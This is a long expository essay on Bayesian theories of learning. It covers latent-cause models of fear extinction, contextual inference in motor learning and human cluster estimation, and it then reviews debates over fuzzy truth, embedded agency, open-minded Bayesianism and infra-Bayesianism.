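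Kennedy and colleagues reduced the strength of the shocks instead of their frequency. After conditioning rats with 0.8-milliamp shocks, they used shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days and then no shock. Across six experiments, 46 rats given gradual extinction and 47 given standard extinction froze about equally at the end of training, but the gradual group later recovered less fear, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Results from individual experiments, usually with eight rats per group, were less consistent, and in two of them the difference in spontaneous recovery was not significant.

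Two control experiments helped rule out other explanations. Rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order showed as much reinstatement as rats given standard extinction. Switching straight to the weakest shock didn't reduce reinstatement either, so the rats had not simply come to remember the shock as mild. Cochran and Cisler's model predicted both results.

But their model failed two other tests. It predicted that gradual extinction would still help if it was done in a different chamber from conditioning, or three weeks later instead of the next day. In both cases, it led to more recovery than standard extinction. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a change of place or a long delay also makes the animal more likely to infer a new cause, which other latent-cause models allow. This is plausible, but it means that the results refuted only one specific version of the general theory.

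Studies of people have been less encouraging. In *The effect of gradual extinction training*, Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024) used the 2013 schedules with 108 people. Participants saw pictures of a fish and a bird, one of which was paired with an unpleasant electric pulse. The two groups that received pulses during extinction never lost their conditioned response, so the study couldn't show whether gradual extinction prevented its return. Their ratings suggested that some of them had worked out the pattern of pulses. Wang and colleagues also describe three experiments, with 339 participants in total, in which Quintero and colleagues found no advantage for gradual extinction.

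Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, studied 31 people. Those who had gradual extinction were startled less at the reinstatement test than the other group. Shiban and colleagues reported that the groups had not differed during extinction, but Wang and colleagues say the difference was already present by the end of extinction.

Wang and colleagues also mention an explanation without latent causes, which Mark Bouton and colleagues suggested in 2004. In this account, animals learn what tends to follow a trial with a shock. After standard extinction, a new shock resembles the start of conditioning, when each trial with a shock was followed by another. After extinction with occasional shocks, the animal has learned that a tone without a shock can follow a trial with one. This explains why occasional shocks during extinction slow relearning, but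 to explain the Gradual Reverse group, the account would also have to predict that the spacing of the shocks matters.

### Old movements that return

People lift heavy and light objects, ride bicycles and use scissors without one skill overwriting another. In *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021) proposed the COIN (contextual inference) model to explain how the brain keeps such skills apart.

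COIN gives each context its own estimate of how the environment will disturb a movement, such as how hard it will push the hand to one side. On each attempt, the learner uses sensory cues, the error in the movement and its experience of how contexts follow one another to work out the probability that it is in each context it knows or in a new one. According to *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, which proposes a rival model, the motor command is then the average of the estimates for all contexts, weighted by their probabilities. The paper also says that the learner then updates every estimate, with larger changes for the more probable contexts.

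Because of this weighting, behaviour can change while the memories stay the same. Suppose someone holds a handle that pushes their hand to the left for a long session and then to the right for a short one. They learn to push back with 10 newtons to the right in the first context and 10 to the left in the second, while a third context with no disturbance needs no force. At the end, they consider the second context 90% probable and each of the others 5% probable, so they push left with a net 8.5 newtons. The experimenter then stops giving information about errors. If their beliefs drift back towards the contexts they experienced most often, for instance to 60% for the first, 15% for the second and 25% for the third, they will push right with 4.5 newtons, returning to the old movement with all three memories unchanged. Heald and colleagues distinguish this change in how memories are expressed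 from "proper learning", which creates or updates memories.

An older explanation uses two learning processes, one that learns and forgets quickly and another that learns and forgets slowly. The quick process forgets the second push first, so the slower memory of the first push reappears. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, where two of COIN's authors work, contrasts this with COIN's single mechanism. But spontaneous recovery alone is not enough to choose between them. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* notes that models with several learning speeds reproduce it. Such models can also explain why people learn a movement faster the second time, especially if the learning rate can vary with experience.

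Stronger evidence comes from two effects that COIN predicted before Heald and colleagues found them in experiments. One was evoked recovery, in which a brief reminder of the original disturbance brings back the old adaptation. The other was that the amount people learn from a single trial depends on the context. COIN predicts this because an error should change a memory only to the extent that the learner thinks the corresponding context is active. These results fit inference about contexts well, but they involve so few contexts that a learner with room for ten could behave like one with room for infinitely many.

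### Too many volcanoes

In the experiments on fear and movement, researchers inferred the number of causes or contexts indirectly. In *Bounded rationality in structured density estimation* (2023), Teng, Wenliang and Zhang asked people to report their models directly. They told 21 participants that an unknown number of invisible volcanoes were throwing out rocks. On each trial, 10 or 70 red dots appeared one at a time along a line to show where rocks had landed. Participants then marked each volcano's position and adjusted its spread and its share of the rocks, while the screen displayed the resulting curve. The true distributions had one to four clusters.

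The reported curves were closer to the true distribution after 70 dots than after 10. Participants reported an average of 2.6 volcanoes after 10 dots and 3.2 after 70, and these averages depended little on the true number. When the dots came from a single bell curve, their counts were therefore less accurate after 70 dots than after 10. A second experiment with other distributions gave similar results. In a third, participants saw numbers instead of dots and reported an average of 2.8 clusters after 10 numbers and 4.3 after 70. When the numbers were spread five times as widely, participants reported about the same number of clusters, with gaps about five times as wide.

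This resembles the failure of Dirichlet process mixtures to count groups, but the mechanism is probably different. Participants reported distinct clusters that barely overlapped, rather than tiny extra groups, and this put bumps in curves that should have been smooth. They already reported too many clusters after 10 dots. Teng and colleagues attribute this to a strong expectation that clusters are narrow. In their fitted models, people expected a cluster to be only 20–35% as wide as the whole distribution, so a single broad bell curve looked like several clusters.

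To explain why the count stayed near three, they replaced the fixed parameter a with one that falls as the number of clusters K grows:

α = α₀e^(−rK)

When r is positive, each new cluster makes the next one less likely. Teng and colleagues also let the learner be less sensitive to the sizes of existing clusters than the restaurant rule requires. Their model fitted people's reports better than the restaurant rule in all three experiments, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It is not order-invariant, and they argue that it shouldn't be, because an order-invariant learner would have to remember every dot and reconsider its grouping after each new one.

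The expected number of clusters in Teng and colleagues' model seems to grow without limit, although they present it as having a finite limit. If K stopped growing, α would stay constant, and new clusters would keep appearing, as they do under the restaurant rule. The growth is very slow, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of observations. With α₀ = r = 1, about 3 clusters are expected after a million observations, compared with 14 under the restaurant rule with a = 1. An experiment with 70 dots could not distinguish such slow growth from a fixed maximum.

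The task may also exaggerate how badly people count. Participants knew that their bonus depended on the accuracy of the predicted curve, not the number of volcanoes, and they received no feedback. Someone who believed in a single volcano could still have used several to draw a lopsided curve. But this would not explain why participants drew several bumps when the dots came from a single bell curve, since one volcano would have given a smoother and more accurate answer.

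### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Researchers who build a Bayesian model of behaviour must specify a prior, a set of possible causes and how beliefs turn into actions, and they can usually choose these so that the observed behaviour looks rational. In latent-cause theory, for example, researchers cannot observe the causes a rat infers, so they use whether its fear returns as evidence of whether it inferred a new one.

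Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, calls the general difficulty a persistent identifiability problem, because many explanations usually fit the same behaviour. Anderson intended rational analysis to help with this by limiting researchers to models of ideal solutions. But people systematically depart from those solutions. Their estimates drift towards irrelevant numbers they have just considered, and they give too much weight to unlikely events with extreme consequences. Exact solutions are also often impossible to compute, at least in the time a brain has to respond.

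The usual reply is that people approximate. They might consider a few possibilities drawn at random from the posterior instead of calculating it in full. If the evidence makes one answer 70% probable and the other 30%, always choosing the more probable answer is right 70% of the time. Someone who draws one possibility and acts on it is right 58% of the time, and someone who draws three and follows the majority is right 61% of the time. If each draw takes effort, stopping after one or a few can be sensible. Davis reports that this idea explains the common finding that the spread of answers across people often matches the posterior, although each person should pick the most probable answer. It can also explain order effects, as in Anderson's model, where the learner keeps only one grouping.

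Davis raises two objections to treating people as approximate Bayesians. Some inference problems are intractable even when an approximate answer is good enough, and with limited resources a simple non-Bayesian rule can do better than an approximation to Bayes' rule. He therefore recommends studying how people choose their representation of a problem together with their method for solving it. The approximation also gives researchers one more thing to adjust to fit the data. Teng and colleagues, for instance, followed earlier work in assuming that people track a single grouping. They note that such a learner could not easily revise its earlier groupings, so evidence that people often revise theirs would count against the assumption.

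Small modelling decisions add to the flexibility. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* reports a simulation of COIN that treats a one-minute break as 15 trials without feedback. This seems reasonable, but COIN's prediction for the break depends on it.

The charge that these models can fit anything is therefore too strong for the specific models but about right for the general framework. COIN predicted evoked recovery in advance, and Cochran and Cisler's model made wrong predictions about place and delay. The claim that an animal infers latent causes predicts very little without a prior or a rule for when to add a cause. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, defends the Bayesian approach by citing quantitative predictions in almost every area of cognition that behavioural scientists have studied. Critics could reply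 that a framework that can fit anything would also succeed everywhere, so the number of areas matters less than how many of the predictions could have failed.

### Building models from learned parts

Recent work tries to reduce this freedom by requiring one model to explain several tasks. In the preprint *Augmenting the Bayesian Brain with learned and reusable world-model components*, Findling, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that Bayesian models of cognition usually rely on slow, repeated calculations and on a structure that a researcher specifies for each task. They propose neural network modules that each learn part of a world model. The networks also learn to produce the result of an inference directly, instead of calculating it anew each time. Someone who has learned how a hidden state changes in one task can then reuse the relevant module in a task that looks different but has the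 same hidden dynamics.

This predicts that people can sometimes do a new task without practice. It also predicts that the parameters describing a person's inferences in one task will correlate with those in another only when the two tasks share a component. Findling and colleagues report that human behaviour confirmed both predictions. The selective correlations help answer the objection that the account is too flexible, because a parameter fitted in one task has to predict something in another. A general difference in ability would not explain them, since it would produce correlations between all the tasks.

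*Compositional meta-learning* (2025) builds a similar model from modules that each perform a reusable computation. It draws on earlier studies of recurrent neural networks, which found that a network trained on many tasks develops patterns of activity that several tasks share. The network learns a new task much faster if it can reuse one of these patterns than if it has to develop a new one.

Reusing parts allows a different kind of growth from the restaurant rule, because combining parts can produce a model with a new form. In a latent-cause model, by contrast, the researcher chooses the form of every new cause in advance, such as a probability of shock, and the learner only estimates its details. *Modeling open-world cognition as on-demand synthesis of probabilistic models* extends this idea of combining parts by proposing that people build a small, custom model for each unfamiliar situation.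 In its computer implementation, a language model finds relevant background knowledge and writes a probabilistic program, which then performs the inference. Tenenbaum describes the same approach and argues that language helps people recombine pieces of models they already have.

A learner of this kind can grow without representing an infinite prior. But its probabilities at any moment cover only the model it has just built, so its uncertainty doesn't reflect considerations it failed to retrieve. A rat that infers a new latent cause had already reserved some probability for one, whereas a person who builds a new model after a surprise may have had no earlier probability for Bayes' rule to revise, like the traveller who had never heard of pandas.

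## Can a Bayesian agent stand for a mind? The dispute between Ngo and Wentworth

When someone builds a new model after a surprise, they can use Bayes' rule to weigh it against their old ones, but not to come up with it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in a 2024 essay that almost all the work of science is constructing models, and that Bayesianism offers almost no help with it. John Wentworth disagreed in the comments, where he gave his example of the fully measured gas.

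Ngo breaks Bayesianism into five claims: an ideal reasoner thinks in propositions that are either true or false, gives each a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), treats credences as subjective, keeps them consistent with the axioms of probability, and revises them by Bayes' rule. Ngo rejects the first claim, while many of the rival views he lists accept it and reject a later one.

### Vague claims and approximate models

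Many ordinary statements are not simply true or false. Whether something is "large" depends on the comparison. "There's a grocery store 500 metres away" is probably true as an approximation and false as an exact measurement. Ngo borrows another example from the writer David Chapman: someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, and then learns that the water is in the cells of an eggplant. Ngo proposes giving such statements fuzzy truth values, which range from 0 to 1.

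He also proposed reasoning in terms of whole models of the world. A spherical model of the Earth is close to the truth and better than a flat one, although the planet's radius is about 21 kilometres greater at the equator than at the poles. A reasoner who has to call each proposition true or false must call both "the Earth is a sphere" and "the Earth is flat" false, and can't express that the first is closer to the truth. General relativity would also count as false, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics and so can't be exactly true.

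Ngo also argues that measuring evidence in bits makes no sense for scientific discovery. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities. If everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit towards unifying quantum theory and relativity, he says, physicists would have finished long ago. This argument is not conclusive, because a Bayesian can reply that the physicists' bits overlap, or that identifying the right theory takes a great many bits. But the reply assumes that the right theory is already on a list of candidates, and Ngo's complaint is that nobody has such a list. He would use Bayesianism only where people have already constructed all the relevant models and exactly one of them is exactly true.

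### What "extinct" means

Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Ngo imagines asking whether "extinct" covers people who have engineered themselves into a different species, people who have uploaded their minds to computers, or people who are all frozen and awaiting revival. If the friend has never considered these cases, then according to Ngo there is no fact about whether the original claim included them.

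Wentworth would treat the meaning of the sentence as a latent variable, S. The words, the conversation around them and anything the friend says about their intentions are evidence about S. He accepts that S may remain uncertain even for a listener who knows the complete physical state of the friend, or of the world. Each possible meaning makes the sentence either true or false, so the listener needs probabilities but not fuzzy truth.

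To see how this works, suppose the listener expects a 10% chance that everyone will be dead in 100 years, a 20% chance that everyone will have uploaded and no biological humans will be left, and a 70% chance that biological humans will still exist. They also think it 60% likely that "extinct" covers uploading. Their probability for the friend's claim is

0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.22

Suppose the century passes and everyone has uploaded. The listener can inspect every computer and every surviving record of the friend's brain. The listener's probability that the friend was right becomes 60% and stays there. Ngo asked what would resolve such uncertainty, and Wentworth answered that nothing would.

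The listener could ask the friend to be more precise, as another commenter recommended. That often works, but the friend may have no answer ready. Ngo adds that even when people have considered a possibility before, their answer might depend on how someone presents it. The friend might call the same outcome extinction if told that no living human bodies remain, and survival if told that everyone has moved to a pleasant new home. Someone with a complete physical description of the friend could predict both answers without learning which one gives the meaning of the original sentence.

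### A credence that nothing can settle

Wentworth's position is mathematically sound. A model can contain variables beyond those that describe the physical world. As *towards a less bullshit model of semantics* points out, the values of such latent variables need not correspond to events in the distribution they extend. "S covers uploading" need not correspond to any set of physical worlds, so specifying the physical world completely need not determine S.

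The purpose of the 60% is less clear. A credence usually guides bets, and its owner can be right or wrong. A second listener who puts the chance at 30% would have given the friend's claim a probability of 16%, where the first listener gave it 22%. If everyone uploads, the two listeners will disagree forever without either losing a bet. If they make the same predictions about everything people will say and do, it isn't obvious that they disagree about the world at all.

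Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell describe the general problem themselves in *Natural Latents*. They consider two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but use completely different latent variables. One agent might explain the rolls of a die by an unknown bias, while the other treats the rolls as correlated without modeling a bias. One agent can therefore assign a high probability to a value of a latent variable that has no counterpart in the other's model. Wentworth and Lorell have devoted much of their research to finding conditions under which different agents' latent variables will correspond.

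They can answer the charge that such a credence is useless by pointing out that people's values often concern latent variables. Someone who wants their spouse to be happy would not be satisfied if the spouse only looked happy. Similarly, someone who wants humanity to survive may have to decide whether to support uploading, and a 60% credence that it counts as extinction would affect the decision. But when every physical fact is known and the friend never settled the matter, choosing the number looks more like deciding what to care about than like estimating something.

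About a year later, in a review of his own essay, Ngo wrote that Wentworth had treated vagueness as uncertainty that no data can resolve. The two differ, he argued, because uncertainty obeys the laws of probability and vagueness doesn't. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence between 0.8 and 0.9 to reflect the vagueness of "sphere". Every point on a sphere's surface is by definition equally far from the centre, so it seems he must give at least 0.8 to the claim that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre. But that claim is false, because the Earth has mountains.

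This example doesn't refute Wentworth's method as he described it. The definition holds if "sphere" means an exact sphere, and the Earth is a sphere if the word means something roughly round, but neither meaning makes both premises true. A listener who gives the rough meaning 85% can consistently give 85% to "the Earth is a sphere", 15% to the exact definition, and 0% to the false conclusion. The mistake would be to let the meaning of a word vary in one premise and hold it fixed in the other.

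Ngo expected clever workarounds of this kind and thought they missed the main issue. He suggested that uncertainty arises within a fixed way of using language, while vagueness concerns which way to use it. This seems to fit the Earth example better. A surveyor who has measured every mountain and still hesitates to call the Earth a sphere lacks a convention for using the word, and it would be odd to call that ignorance.

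The review also says that the essay put its two proposals in the wrong order. Ngo now considers most formal accounts of fuzzy truth fairly useless, and says his main point was about reasoning with models. He thinks people who reason this way will find it hard to avoid giving models something like degrees of truth, even if nobody yet knows how.

### The liar and degrees of truth

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, partly defended fuzzy truth on different grounds. A reasoner that can think about its own beliefs will want to say that some of them are true, in the language it uses for everything else. It can then form the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

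With fuzzy values, the claim that a sentence with value v is false can have the value 1 − v. The paradoxical sentence must then satisfy

v = 1 − v

so its value is 1/2. A third value by itself would not be enough, because "This sentence is either false or half true" would cause the same trouble again. The logic that Demski recommends, due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, uses the whole range from 0 to 1 and allows only continuous truth functions, meaning those without sudden jumps. Any continuous function from this range to itself has at least one point where its output equals its input, so every such self-referring sentence has a consistent value.

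The drawback is that nobody can express "absolutely true". The sentence "This sentence is less than absolutely true" would need a function that equals 1 for every truth value below 1 and jumps to 0 at 1. A continuous substitute might stay at 1 until the truth value v reaches 0.9, then fall in a straight line to 0 at v = 1, which gives the sentence the value 10/11, or about 0.91. Demski compares this with baldness, where people can agree that one man is balder than another without agreeing where baldness begins. He also concedes that words such as "every" and "some" can reintroduce jumps, and that the known fix is complicated.

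Wentworth accepted that self-reference needs something like fuzzy truth, but expected it to look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes, and Demski agreed. Self-reference therefore supports Ngo less than it first appears to, since giving the liar sentence a value of 1/2 does not help anyone decide how true the spherical model of the Earth is. Demski also doubted that models are an alternative to propositions, because a computer program is a model and one can describe it completely by stating the value of each bit. Ngo replied that he accepts crisp propositions inside a model, but wants degrees of truth for the claim that the model fits some part of reality.

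### A finite program for an unbounded world

Part of the dispute is about what a Bayesian agent looks like. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell described one whose world model is a moderately sized program. People often imagine instead a machine that lists every possible state of the world, attaches a probability to each, and goes through the whole list after every observation. Wentworth and Lorell's agent behaves roughly like that machine but doesn't store the list.

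The agent saves storage by recording which variables directly affect which others. A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. If each variable depends directly on at most two others, the agent needs at most four probabilities per variable, or 400 numbers in all. Doubling the number of variables doubles the storage instead of squaring it.

A program that calls itself lets an agent represent a world larger than its memory, provided that the world is repetitive enough. Wentworth and Lorell's example computes factorials: the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. Those few lines describe an infinite diagram, with a chain of causes for every whole number. To find the factorial of 4, the agent unrolls only five copies of the repeated piece, one for each number from 4 down to 0. It can reuse a submodel of a tree or a family in the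 same way.

Updating is local too. The agent learns nothing about the price of petrol from seeing a bird fly past the window, so the observation should affect only a few nearby parts of the model. When the agent orders lunch, it compares the differences the options make, without calculating the value of everything else it cares about. It may also store old results, which can become inconsistent with one another and stay that way until the agent stops to think. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that nobody yet knows exactly what the updating algorithm looks like for large models.

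Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss nonparametric priors when they describe this agent, but it could hold one. A short program can implement the restaurant rule by seating a customer, drawing the properties of a new table if one is needed, and calling itself for the next customer. The program's length is fixed, but the number of tables has no limit. The agent can therefore grow by using more and more copies of its existing parts, though reusing a part doesn't give it a new type of part. It can also be unsure how the parts connect, since they expect a realistic agent to consider several causal diagrams.

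*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, by a colleague of Wentworth's, explains that Wentworth claims a Bayesian model often approximates the behaviour of brains well, not that brains contain tables of probabilities. The approximation improves for minds with more resources and a longer history of selection. Even a bacterium can be usefully modelled as having goals and beliefs, though it probably doesn't reason about causes. The post also says that an agent will need a new model with new latent variables if the environment changes. Whether the agent gets them by Bayes' rule depends on whether its old program already allowed for them.

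### Another table or a new kind of thing

When the restaurant rule adds a table, everything about the new table comes from a distribution the modeller chose beforehand, as with the rat's latent causes, so the agent can calculate how well "something new" explains an observation.

A nonparametric prior of this sort reserves probability for new members of a known kind. An agent with such a prior over the causes of extinction would consider wars, plagues and asteroids, and keep some probability for a cause it had not thought of. Uploading raises doubts about whether "alive or extinct" is the right question, rather than adding a cause to the list. An agent whose model describes every future by the number of living humans cannot represent those doubts, however much probability it reserves for unseen causes.

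This distinction depends on how broadly the modeller defines a kind. If the distribution for new tables ranges over all computer programs, almost anything counts as another member of a known kind. Solomonoff's predictor is roughly an agent of this type. Ngo thinks it is so different from anything a realistic agent can do that it is better not to think of it as idealized reasoning. For an agent that can consider only a tiny fraction of the programs, the distinction still applies, but it now depends on whether the agent can find a given hypothesis.

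### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why an agent can't escape the problem by adopting a large enough prior. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and could in principle hold a complete model of it in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to understand. Emmy's head is smaller than that world, and a complete model would also have to include her head. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules some out, but Emmy can't store even one fully accurate possibility.

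Her prior therefore fails realizability, which requires the true world to have some probability. A Bayesian without realizability still has one guarantee, similar to Solomonoff's bound. Its total surprise is at most a fixed amount more than that of someone who followed any one of its hypotheses. This guarantee is relative, so it helps little if every hypothesis is bad.

Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong. The posterior may never settle, its probabilities may not match observed frequencies, and the estimates of averages, latent variables and causes may be badly wrong. A simple case shows the first two failures. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent believes that it lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically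 differ by about 100, which gives odds of about 10³⁷ to one in favor of one of the two wrong answers. As the lead switches between heads and tails, the agent goes from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, and it keeps doing so forever.

Some people doubt that a real agent can learn anything from an ideal one in this situation. According to a commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, theories of ideal agents have the agent search through every practical strategy and follow the best. The search itself is impractical, so no real agent performs it, and any averaging a real agent does happens within a single strategy. On this view, a strong chess player does not approximate the rule "consult all possible players and weight them by past success", even if following the rule would lead to the same moves.

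Another commenter answered with a different example from chess. Searching through every possible game would give perfect play but is impossible. Searching a few moves ahead and then roughly judging the position works well, so the ideal has helped. The critic replied that many procedures approach the same ideal and their early steps differ enormously in quality, so knowing the ideal isn't enough to identify a good approximation. For instance, several infinite series can be used to calculate π. Ten terms of the simplest give 3.04, while a single term of one found by Srinivasa Ramanujan gives π correct to six decimal places.

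Ngo seems right that approximating an ideal doesn't show that a method is good. In Wentworth and Lorell's picture, most of the success would come from choosing good submodels and latent variables, which Bayes' rule takes as given. But the ideal is still useful for detecting some mistakes, such as counting the same evidence twice.

### Making room for a hypothesis nobody had

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed open-minded Bayesianism, a way for an agent to add hypotheses. The agent keeps a catch-all, "something else", alongside the hypotheses it can state. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, the agent takes it out of the catch-all and gives it some of the probability. The old hypotheses keep their probabilities relative to one another.

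Suppose an agent assigns 60% probability to a coin being fair, 30% to it landing heads 70% of the time, and 10% to "something else". Twenty tosses then strictly alternate between heads and tails. After seeing them, a friend suggests that the coin might be rigged to alternate. The agent goes back to its original probabilities and moves one percentage point from "something else" to the friend's hypothesis. The alternating rule gives the twenty tosses a probability of 1/2, since the first could have been either side, while a fair coin gives them about one in a million. After the agent updates on the tosses, the friend's hypothesis is about 8,000 times as probable as the fair and 70%-heads hypotheses combined.

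So data collected before anyone thought of a theory can support it, as often happens in science. The choice of one percentage point is arbitrary. If the agent had moved a hundredth as much, the odds would be about 80 to one, though twenty more alternating tosses would raise them to about 90 million to one. The choice hardly matters when there is plenty of evidence, but it may decide the answer when there is little.

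The agent can't calculate the posterior probability of the remaining catch-all, because nobody has specified how likely twenty alternating tosses are if the coin does "something else". This is the formal difference between a catch-all and a new restaurant table, whose contents have a distribution. Wenmackers and Romeijn represent the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, so the agent can compare the hypotheses it has stated but can't say exactly how probable it is that they are all wrong.

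The rule about keeping old ratios can also fail. In 2021 Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued that a new idea may be a reason to change the relative probabilities of old ones. For example, someone thinks a colleague is equally likely to be at home or in the office, and then first considers that today may be a public holiday. Home and the office are still the only possible places, but home should now seem more likely. The person has observed nothing, so Bayes' rule doesn't require the change, and the ratio rule forbids it. A general account of growing awareness would have to specify when a thought justifies reassessing the old probabilities, and the holiday example suggests that this depends on what the thought is.

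### Certain of learning the truth

The philosopher Gordon Belot raised a different objection in 2013. The agents in his argument have considered every possible record of observations, so nothing lies outside their model. He argued that they are still overconfident, because the convergence theorems imply that they must be certain they will eventually learn the truth.

Suppose an agent watches an endless series of coin tosses and wants to know whether heads will ever stop for good. It gives probability 1/2 to the coin staying fair forever and 1/2 to somebody eventually swapping it for a coin with two tails. It spreads the second half over all possible swap times, with probabilities that fall roughly as one over the square of the time. If the thousandth toss is heads, the agent's probability that the coin will ever be swapped is about 0.1%. Twenty-three tails in a row then raise it to 94%. A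 single head after that shows that the swap hasn't happened and brings the probability back to about 0.1%.

In some records, this repeats without end. Each run of tails is just long enough to make the agent more than 90% confident that heads have stopped, and then a head appears. The runs must get longer as the tosses continue, reaching about 43 tails after a million tosses, so a fair coin will almost surely stop producing them at some point. The agent gives the set of all such records a probability of exactly zero.

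Belot observed that this collection is very large in the topological sense used in the consistency results. Any finite record could be the start of such a sequence, and the sequences on which the agent succeeds form a topologically negligible set. Yet a Bayesian agent can't assign even a one-in-a-billion probability to failure, whereas a modest person would leave some room for it.

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that the topological standard of modesty would require an agent to hold an extreme opinion about frequencies before seeing a single toss. In the topological sense, the share of heads in a typical record never settles down, but swings forever between almost none and almost all. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that Belot has measured overconfidence correctly, but it does not explain why the agent should be certain, as opposed to very confident, that the awkward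 records won't occur.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the certainty comes from countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of one of infinitely many exclusive events occurring is the sum of their separate probabilities. Belot's argument depends on this axiom because the convergence theorems do. Some Bayesians, including de Finetti, have never accepted it as a requirement of rationality. Without it, an agent can consistently doubt that it will converge on the truth. But rejecting the axiom also permits strange beliefs, such as being sure that a lottery will pick some whole number while giving every particular number a probability of zero.

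Belot's argument seems less worrying than the failure of realizability. The agent that thought a fair coin must be biased one way or the other would also have been certain beforehand that it would learn the truth, but it went wrong on records that a fair coin routinely produces. Its certainty was conditional on a model that left out the obvious possibility that the coin was fair, and dropping countable additivity would not have added that possibility.

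### Sets of distributions

Brian Weatherson answered Belot in 2015 by giving up the single prior. He argued that an agent whose state of mind is a set of probability distributions need not be certain that it will succeed. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism also uses sets of distributions, but for a different purpose. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP in 2022 that they developed it to analyse learning when one can't assume that the environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In a 2021 AXRP interview, she had said that the same difficulty arises in the problem of agents embedded in their world.

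In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might be "every even-numbered toss is the opposite of the toss before it", with nothing assumed about the odd-numbered tosses. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that obey the rule. It can be correct even if a process too complicated for the agent to model determines the odd tosses. An agent that relied on it could bet on the even tosses and decline to bet on the others. This suits Emmy, who can't describe her whole world but may be able to describe some regularities in it.

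The agent rates each action by its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. Suppose its set contains every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.7, and someone offers an even-money bet of one pound. The expected value of backing heads ranges from a loss of 20 pence to a gain of 40, and that of backing tails from a loss of 40 pence to a gain of 20. The agent declines both bets, whereas an ordinary Bayesian with any single probability other than 0.5 would accept one of them. Expected value is linear in the probability, so the worst case is always at an end of the range. With more outcomes, the set might be a triangle of distributions, and the agent would need to store and check only its three corners.

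Two readers of *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* disagreed about how much infra-Bayesianism achieves. One found it more convincing than most alternatives to ordinary probability, because it gives guarantees about learning when the truth is outside the usual hypothesis class. The other considered it a good computational tool but was suspicious of the argument that an agent who is totally uncertain which distribution is correct must consider them all.

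The guarantees still need the true world to lie in at least one of the sets. This is a weaker form of realizability, achieved by making the hypotheses less specific. A set wide enough to contain every possible world meets the condition automatically but makes almost every bet look like a loss. Infra-Bayesianism also doesn't explain how anyone thinks of uploading for the first time, because the agent has to be able to state the regularity it relies on. Nor would it settle what the friend meant by "extinct". If the listener allowed every probability from 0 to 1 that the word covers uploading, they would cautiously plan as though it did whenever that made an outcome worse.
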